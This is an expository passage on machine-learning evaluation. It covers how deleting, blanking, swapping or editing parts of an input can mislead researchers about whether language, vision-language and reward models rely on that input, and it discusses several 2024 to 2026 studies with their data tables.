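Removing one input at a time can also make a model seem to ignore an input it uses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls an event *causally overdetermined* if it has several causes that would each have been enough to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives a standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and the bottle breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it, so someone who removed one rock at a time would see the bottle break anyway and conclude that neither rock was a cause.

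Mueller writes about components inside neural networks, but inputs can raise the same problem. Suppose a model given the hypothesis "Nobody is working at the harbour" reads the premise about the two men but has also learned that "nobody" usually means contradiction. If we replace the premise with something uninformative, the model still gets the right label from the word "nobody". It also gets the right label if we keep the premise and reword the hypothesis as "The harbour is free of workers", because it can rely on the premise. Neither change alters the answer, although the model used both the premise and the word "nobody".

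How visible this is depends on how the model combines the premise and the cue. Suppose contradiction starts at a probability of 50%, and the premise and the cue can each add 4 to its log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that contradiction is the label). One model adds the two contributions and another uses only the larger.

| What is available | Probability of contradiction if the model adds them (%) | If it uses the larger (%) |
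|---|---|---|
| Premise and cue | 99.97 | 98.2 |
| Premise only | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Cue only | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 |

Removing only one of the two parts of the input would not change accuracy for either model. In the model that adds, it would still lower the log-odds from 8 to 4. In the other model, nothing would change until both parts were removed.

Mueller expects that causes in a neural network will often add up, which makes each of them measurable. Mueller also wrote in 2024 that nobody had documented simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. A related case, *preemption*, does occur. When researchers switch off one component, another takes over its function. The equivalent for inputs would be a model that relies on the cue when there is one and otherwise on the premise. Rewording the hypothesis to remove the cue wouldn't change the model's answer, even though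 the cue had produced it.

Shared information is a property of the data, so it does not establish that a model's decision is overdetermined. Each input can be enough to determine the answer even when the model uses only one of them.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows why the choice of test items matters so much. Suppose a system has two yes/no inputs, and the only permitted cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1), which require different actions. We can then discard either input and still choose the right action. If the mixed cases (0, 1) and (1, 0) are also possible and the right action depends only on the first input, we can discard only the second. A data set in which the cue and the evidence always agree is like the two-case version, because no score on it can show which of them a model needs.

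Simas also gives a practical example, a digit classifier that reads an image in 16 blocks. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce all its predictions, but 15 were needed to do so over every combination of values the blocks could take. The four extra blocks had seemed unnecessary only because none of the held-out inputs required them.

In Srikanth and Rudinger's edited items, the hypothesis cue and the new premise disagree. These items show which one determines the model's answer in a conflict, but not whether both contributed when they agreed. Mueller recommends removing several components at once, and also activating a component where it was inactive. An experimenter could similarly add "nobody" to hypotheses that the premise neither supports nor rules out, and see whether the model starts to answer "contradiction".

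*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found the same difficulty inside a language model. Removing any single unit that carried a certain grammatical feature changed the predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance", since many units carried the feature. It recommends removing the feature from all of them at once.

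### Moving the cue and leaving the error

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) study a newer kind of task and separate whether a cue exists from whether a model uses it. A language model, called the judge, reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. The log is the evidence, and the query is the same for every item.

One set has 311 logs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. Each log has 30 steps. Each failure was caused by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. The later steps contain no record of the agent's reasoning, so a rule that picks the last step with reasoning finds the error in 310 of the 311 logs without using any of the log's text.

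That shows what a model could gain from the cue. To test whether judges use it, Xu and Gao had another language model write task-related reasoning for all the later steps, so the reasoning now ran to step 30. They left the error's position and text unchanged.

| Judge | Accuracy on original logs (%) | Accuracy after the cue moved (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 54.7 | −4.2 |
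| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 | 48.2 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.4 | 46.9 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7 and 99.7 | 64.0 and 68.8 | −35.7 and −30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 100.0 and 99.7 | 2.3 and 0.6 | −97.7 and −99.0 |

The fine-tuned judges had trained on other ALFAgent logs and their labels. They seem far better than GPT-4.1 on the original logs, but most of the smaller model's success, and about a third of the larger one's, disappeared when the reasoning no longer stopped at the error.

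The added text could also have confused the judges for other reasons. For comparison, Xu and Gao tested a classifier that scores each step separately and therefore can't detect where the reasoning stops. It lost 9.0 points, as much as the worst-affected ordinary judge and far less than any fine-tuned one. In another check, they added a generic sentence to the steps before the error, which left the cue in place. The two fine-tuned judges they tested this way lost no points.

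A judge that simply chose the last step with reasoning would now answer "step 30". The fine-tuned judges rarely did so: in each run, at most 26 of about 310 answers moved to step 30, and most of the others that changed went to different late steps. Counting only the answers that moved with the cue would have missed how these judges depended on it, so Xu and Gao also report the loss of accuracy.

The results for the ordinary judges are less conclusive. They can't have relied heavily on where the reasoning stops, because that would have given them nearly 100%, and they originally scored 51–59%. But the wording of the faulty step is also a cue, since the classifier that reads one step at a time found all 311 errors.

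Rewording the faulty step made no measurable difference to GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. However, the new wording kept the content of the mistake, and the classifier still found 273 of 285 errors. Xu and Gao also moved one cue and reworded the other, but in separate tests, so either cue could have made up for the change to the other. They acknowledge that a careful reader might spot some mistakes from the faulty step alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the ordinary judges compare a step with the rest of the log, which is what the benchmark is supposed to test.

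### Gains and losses against a cue

When moving a cue isn't practical, a researcher can at least compare a judge's correct answers with those of a predictor that has only the cue. Xu and Gao define the gains G as the share of items that only the judge gets right, and the losses L as the share that only the predictor gets right. Items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out:

judge's accuracy − predictor's accuracy = G − L

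They applied this to GPT-4.1 on three more sets of logs. On AFTraj, the predictor is a trained classifier that reads only the current step. On DVD, a set of logs from video agents, the predictor always picks the final step. On Aegis, where several agents work together and the judge must identify all the faulty ones, the predictor picks every agent.

| Set | Items | Both right | Only GPT-4.1 right | Only the predictor right | Neither right |
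|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFTraj | 163 | 36 | 46 | 46 | 35 |
| DVD | 168 | 84 | 27 | 39 | 18 |
| Aegis | 600 | 0 | 124 | 9 | 467 |

On AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and the classifier each get 82 items right, but they share only 36 successes, slightly fewer than the 41 we would expect if their successes were unrelated. Their equal accuracy therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1 uses the same cues as the classifier.

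The tie also depends on the mix of failures. The classifier leads by 65.7% to 48.1% on the 108 logs where the makers injected the error. On the other 55, where the agents failed without interference, GPT-4.1 leads by 54.5% to 20.0%. GPT-4.1 would lead overall if the share of natural failures were larger.

DVD shows why an evaluation should also count the errors that a simple rule finds and the model misses. GPT-4.1 finds 27 of the 45 errors that the final-step rule misses, or 60%. Xu and Gao call this figure residual accuracy, although it doesn't involve removing any of the judge's input. It shows that GPT-4.1 can find errors without that cue. But GPT-4.1 also misses 39 errors that the rule finds, and it scores 7.1 points lower than the rule, which uses none of the text.

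On Aegis, the choice of score matters more. GPT-4.1 names exactly the right set of agents in 124 conversations, and the predictor does so in 9. With micro-F1, which gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scores 50.0% and the predictor 49.2%, because naming everyone catches most of the faulty agents but also wrongly names many others.

Gains are evidence that a judge can succeed where the cue fails, much like correct answers on the "hard" items of SNLI. The items that both methods get right are ambiguous, because GPT-4.1 may have found those 36 errors on AFTraj from the same words as the classifier, by checking the step against earlier ones, or in both ways.

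## Deleting, blanking, swapping and editing an input

Xu and Gao changed the logs and left the judges as they were. The same approach works for a whole premise, image or question, and it tests the very model whose reliance we want to know about. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) write the effect of removing a part p from an input x as

effect = d( M(x), M(x without p) )

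Here M(x) is the model's output and d is any measure of the difference between two outputs. In their example, x is a question about the first US president that includes the line "Hint: B", and p is the hint.

The choice of d matters. If a removal makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, accuracy stays the same. Counting changed answers detects all 20 changes, but misses shifts in probability that are too small to change an answer. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked vision-language models whether an object was in a photograph, then blacked out the object's pixels. In their probability analysis, the average probability of "yes" fell only from 0.93 to 0.77, so most answers stayed the same. But the log-odds of "yes" fell in 86% of cases, and in 62% they fell by more than 1.

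### Lost information or a strange input?

A model trained on pairs of sentences has not been trained on a hypothesis without a premise. If deleting the premise changes the model's answer, the premise may have contributed to that answer, or the model may be reacting to an unfamiliar kind of input. Elazar and colleagues reject plain deletion for this reason, citing a 2019 study by Hooker and others.

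This problem can be large. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained a small transformer to continue number sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52, 56. They then replaced some of the numbers with zeros, but never the last one. The model was almost always right on intact sequences, but its accuracy fell to 95% with 10% of the numbers replaced, 67% with 30% and 23% with 50%.

The test sequences had 40 to 140 numbers, so a person could usually work out the next one from the remaining half. Garg and Beck then trained the model further on sequences with half the numbers replaced. Before this training, its accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers were missing. Afterwards, it didn't fall that far until about 90% were missing. The test sequences were the same, so much of the original loss in accuracy came from unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

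Training on damaged inputs is therefore one remedy, but it can reduce accuracy on intact sequences. That accuracy barely changed after training with half the numbers replaced, but it fell to 92% with 70% replaced and to 60% with 90% replaced. The retrained model is also no longer the one we wanted to study, and it may have learned to use the rest of the input in ways the original never did. This second problem is worse for partial-input baselines.

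Large pretrained models also process damaged and intact text differently from the start. Garg and Beck trained simple classifiers to tell damaged questions from intact ones using a model's internal state. After the first layer, the classifiers had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This doesn't show that this difference changes the answers, because models answered many of the damaged questions correctly.

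### What each change holds fixed

Experimenters can also choose a change that makes the input less strange, but every option alters something besides the information of interest.

| Change | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the part | The wording of the rest | Length and format; a model may ask for the missing part |
| Insert a blank or noise | Length and format | The filler is content too, and a model can answer from it |
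| Swap in the same part from another item | Each part is natural by itself | The two parts rarely belong together, so the correct answer usually changes |
| Edit one detail | Almost everything | Often the correct answer, which a person has to check; the edit may leave traces |
| Delete the part and retrain | The items | The model |

Deletions and blanks test what a model does without some information. Swaps and edits, such as Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises, test whether it follows different information. A model can do badly on one kind of test and well on the other.

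### Half a photograph, and none

Lan and colleagues compared several of these changes on 300 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture. The correct answer is "yes" for about half of them. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model:

| Image | Accuracy (%) | Correct when the object is present (%) | Correct when it is absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
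| Normal | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Top half black | 88 | 78 | 99 |
| Three quarters black | 78 | 61 | 95 |
| "No image" | 50 | 0 | 100 |

The 50% in the last row comes from a model that answered "no" every time, not from guessing. Some of the models can't run without an image, so Lan and colleagues used an all-black one for this condition. "No" is a correct answer when the question is whether a black picture contains a baseball glove, but it counts as wrong half the time because the scoring still uses the labels for the original photographs. Six of the seven models almost never answered "yes" for the black image.

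Lan and colleagues take the small drop from 94% to 88% as a sign that accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model depends on what it sees. POPE clearly doesn't require every detail of an image, but half a photograph is still a lot of evidence. The object may be in the visible half, or that half may show a baseball field, where a glove is likely. All the extra errors are on objects that were present in the original image. The black area presumably covered some of those objects, so "no" was a reasonable answer to the picture the model received.

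The type of filler also matters. The prompt for these results allowed "unknown" as an answer, which LLaVA never chose. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of images that were three-quarters noise (15% accuracy), 5% of those that were three-quarters black (80% accuracy) and none of the completely black ones (50% accuracy). Going by accuracy alone, the model would seem to do worse with a noisy photograph than with no photograph. But without the "unknown" option, its accuracy on the noisy images was 60%.

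Models also respond differently to the same blank input. When asked to describe a black image, Gemma-3-12B mentioned objects that weren't there in 99.9% of its replies, compared with 5.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B.

Deleting part of an input may not remove the information it held. Lan and colleagues randomly removed 75% of the image tokens, the pieces of the encoded image that the language model receives. Accuracy fell by only about 3% for LLaVA and Qwen3-VL-4B. As they acknowledge, the image encoder had already mixed information from different regions, so the remaining tokens may still have contained information from the removed ones.

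They also made more targeted changes to photographs that contained the object in question. They blacked out its exact pixels, blacked out a rectangle around it, or had an image editor replace it with something else. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Model | Original | Object's pixels black | Rectangle black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
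| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |

Blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its outline, and the outline of a glove, for example, is fairly good evidence of a glove. A rectangle hides the outline and some of the surroundings. A replacement goes further by showing something else in the object's place. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rectangle results alone would suggest that the model hardly uses the object, but the replacement changed about two thirds of its answers.

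The remaining "yes" answers are a failure. In ordinary photographs, these six models said an absent object was present only 1–12% of the time, compared with 27–63% after the replacement. The rest of the scene probably accounts for most of the difference.

### Swapping one input between items

Elazar and colleagues use swaps in their *counterfactual attentiveness test*. For natural language inference, they take the items that a model labels entailment or contradiction, replace each premise with one from another random item, repeat this five times, and count how many predictions change. Two random sentences are usually unrelated, so the correct label becomes neutral and a model that uses the premise should switch to it. They leave out items that the model already labels neutral because that label should stay the same, so the test can't show whether the model ignored the premise on those items.

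The assumption that random sentences are unrelated doesn't hold for every data set. In a hand-check of 50 swapped items per data set, it held for all the MNLI items but only 70% of the SNLI ones, so Elazar and colleagues dropped SNLI. SNLI's captions mention "a man" or "a woman" so often that two of them can seem to describe the same person, and may then contradict each other.

The models changed 97–100% of their answers on RTE, a smaller inference data set, compared with 47–82% on MNLI. But a high score doesn't prove careful reading. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model relying on word overlap would also score well, because random sentences share few words, even though it would fail on HANS.

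Low scores are ambiguous too, because two unrelated sentences are an unfamiliar input. MNLI's neutral hypotheses are usually about the same subject as their premises. Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs, labelled neutral, to the training data for the language model T5-large. Its score on the test rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 89.3%. The model may have stopped relying on cues in the hypothesis, or it may just have learned that unrelated sentences count as neutral.

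Accuracy and attentiveness can also move in opposite directions. Adding three solved examples per label to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy on MNLI from 53.7% to 77.4%, but lowered its attentiveness from 92.9% to 62.0%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised labels from the data set. A model can still score high on both, as Flan-T5-XL did without any examples (89.5% for accuracy and 98.9% for attentiveness).

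For the two image tasks, they swapped each side of the input in turn:

| Data set | Model | Answers changed by a new image (%) | Answers changed by new text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 | BLIP | 65.1 | 89.6 |
| VQA 2.0 | ViLT | 63.6 | 89.3 |
| NLVR2 | BLIP | 95.9 | 96.0 |
| NLVR2 | ViLT | 93.3 | 93.1 |

The paper concludes that models are more attentive to images than to text. Its own results on VQA 2.0 suggest the opposite, since new text changed more answers than new images did.

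However, a question swap is more likely than an image swap to change the correct answer. A new question often needs a different kind of answer, such as a colour instead of a number. With a new image, the old answer can remain correct, especially if it is "no". This happened in 4 of the 25 image swaps that Elazar and colleagues checked by hand, and in none of the 25 question swaps. If that rate is typical, a perfect model would change only 84% of its answers after an image swap. This would explain part of the gap on VQA 2.0, but probably not all of it.

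### Reward models without the problem

Experiments on reward models show how deletion and swapping can seem to support opposite conclusions. Xu and colleagues gave reward models solutions to mathematics problems and changed the problem in three ways. They deleted it, shuffled the problems so that each solution came with the wrong problem, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They measured how far the score moved in either direction.

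For Skywork 1.5B, a small reward model, deleting the problem changed the scores least. Shuffling changed them more, and changing the numbers had the largest effect, particularly on the school word problems in GSM8K. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is consistent, and depend little on understanding the problem.

They also tested reward models on best-of-16 selection, in which a language model writes 16 solutions to each problem and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen solutions, in per cent, averaged over four benchmarks.

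| Reward model | Solutions per problem | No reward model | With the problem | Problem deleted | Problems shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, trained on final outcomes | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, trained on individual steps | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues stress that Skywork 1.5B lost only 0.4 points without the problem, but it had added only 2.1 points with it. The Llama models are more informative because they added 10.4 and 8.2 points. Without the problem, they kept 71% and 77% of those gains. For the Llama model trained on final outcomes, deleting the problem lowered accuracy to 32.2%, the same level as deleting the first half of the solution.

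Another possible explanation for the small effect of deletion is that a solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem and names the quantities being calculated, so a model can work out most of the problem from it. Even a careful checker could then find many of the errors without seeing the problem.

The results with shuffled problems support this explanation. Shuffling eliminated the whole gain for both Llama models and nearly all of it for Skywork 7B. A reward model that ignored the problem would do no worse with the wrong problem, so these models evidently use the problem when they have it.

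A change in score is often right, too, because a correct solution usually becomes wrong when the numbers in the problem change. With shuffled problems, nearly every solution is wrong, so an ideal reward model would score them all near zero and choose more or less at random. Its accuracy would then be about the same as with no reward model. The Llama models came close to this.

Skywork 1.5B fits Xu and colleagues' account better. It kept about half of its small gain when the problems were shuffled, so it seems to make less use of a problem that doesn't match the solution. This may be why shuffling changed its scores less than new numbers did, although the solution is usually wrong in both cases.

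The strong reaction to new numbers also doesn't prove that a reward model understands the problem. The model could just be checking whether the numbers in the solution appear in the problem. A better test would keep the numbers and change the question. Suppose a shop has 12 red pens and 5 blue ones, and the question changes from how many pens there are to how many more red pens there are than blue ones. The correct answer changes from 17 to 7, but a model that only matches numbers would still give the old solution a high score.

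### Deleting only some of the words

Garg and Beck also damaged prompts for five open language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were science questions from ARC, multiple-choice questions about common sense, and questions about passages from SQuAD. They deleted words, replaced them with words such as "the" and "of", scrambled letters, or inserted irrelevant sentences. Deleting and replacing words did the most harm, and inserting irrelevant sentences did the least.

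They describe correct answers to damaged prompts as "context restoration", but a model may not have to fill in the missing words to answer correctly. The multiple-choice tasks damaged only the question and left the answer options intact. One ARC question asks which skin surface produces the most heat when someone rubs their hands together. With half of it deleted, it reads "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" The options are dry palms, wet palms, palms covered with oil, and palms covered with lotion. A model could infer the question from what remains, or pick dry palms because the other three are all wet or greasy. Deleting every word of the question turns this into a choices-only test.

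For the SQuAD questions, Garg and Beck damaged both the passage and the question but protected the answer in the passage, so it was always available to copy, even when most of the surrounding text was gone. They acknowledge that stored knowledge may also help the pretrained models. The number sequences are better evidence of recovery from damage, because they have no answer options and don't depend on stored facts.

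A classifier using the model's state after the first layer predicted which damaged prompts the model would get wrong, with an average AUC of 0.78. The 10% of prompts it rated riskiest contained 16–33% of the failures. These figures combine lightly and heavily damaged prompts, so the classifier may partly be detecting how much text is missing.

### Counting the questions that one deletion damages

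When an experimenter deletes words at random, it's hard to know whether the remaining words are still enough to answer the question. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) try to determine this before testing a model, using 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. In each puzzle, the solver gets sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, then has to translate new ones.

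Their *Question Damage Score* for an example j is

D_Q(j) = number of questions that need a word found only in example j

A question needs a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. In a puzzle about Pali, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need it, so deleting that example damages both. An example whose words all appear elsewhere has a score of zero. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example has a score above zero.

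Majmudar and Filatova deleted the highest-scoring example from each puzzle and, in a separate version, a random one. They told three models to write "N/A" if they couldn't answer a question from the examples. Accuracy is the average share of exactly correct answers, with abstentions counted as wrong.

| Model | Complete puzzle (%) | Random example deleted (%) | Highest-scoring example deleted (%) | New abstentions, random deletion | New abstentions, highest-scoring example |
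|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3 | 24.1 | 29.3 | 10 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0 | 69.7 | 66.2 | 0 | 2 |

The small losses don't show that the models ignored the deleted examples. If a puzzle has ten questions and the deletion damages two, accuracy can fall by at most 20 points, and by less if the model had already got one of those two wrong. The abstentions are more worrying, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini almost never started to abstain after a deletion, and Claude did so about as often after a random deletion as after a targeted one.

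Gemini also did at least as well on a damaged version as on the original in 21 of the puzzles, although it had judged the damaged version unsolvable when asked separately. It did better in seven of these, including a Cherokee puzzle where its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%. Majmudar and Filatova suggest that the published puzzles may have been in its training data, or that it may have inferred the missing forms in some other way. Chance could also explain the results, because each model attempted each version only once. In the 14 puzzles where its accuracy didn't change, Gemini may have already answered the affected questions wrongly in the original.

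A damaged question may still be answerable. The score treats every word as a single unit, but a solver may be able to build a missing word from a stem in one example and an ending in another. These puzzles often test that skill. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge this problem and had the three models assess whether the damaged puzzles could still be solved. Gemini rated 13 of the 46 puzzles with a damaging deletion as solvable, Claude rated 18, and GPT-5.4 rated 23.

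The score is most useful for choosing which questions to compare. If a deletion harms the damaged questions no more than the others in the same puzzle, the models either recovered the missing word from the remaining examples or didn't need the deleted example. New puzzles that no model could have seen in training would help separate recovery from memory.
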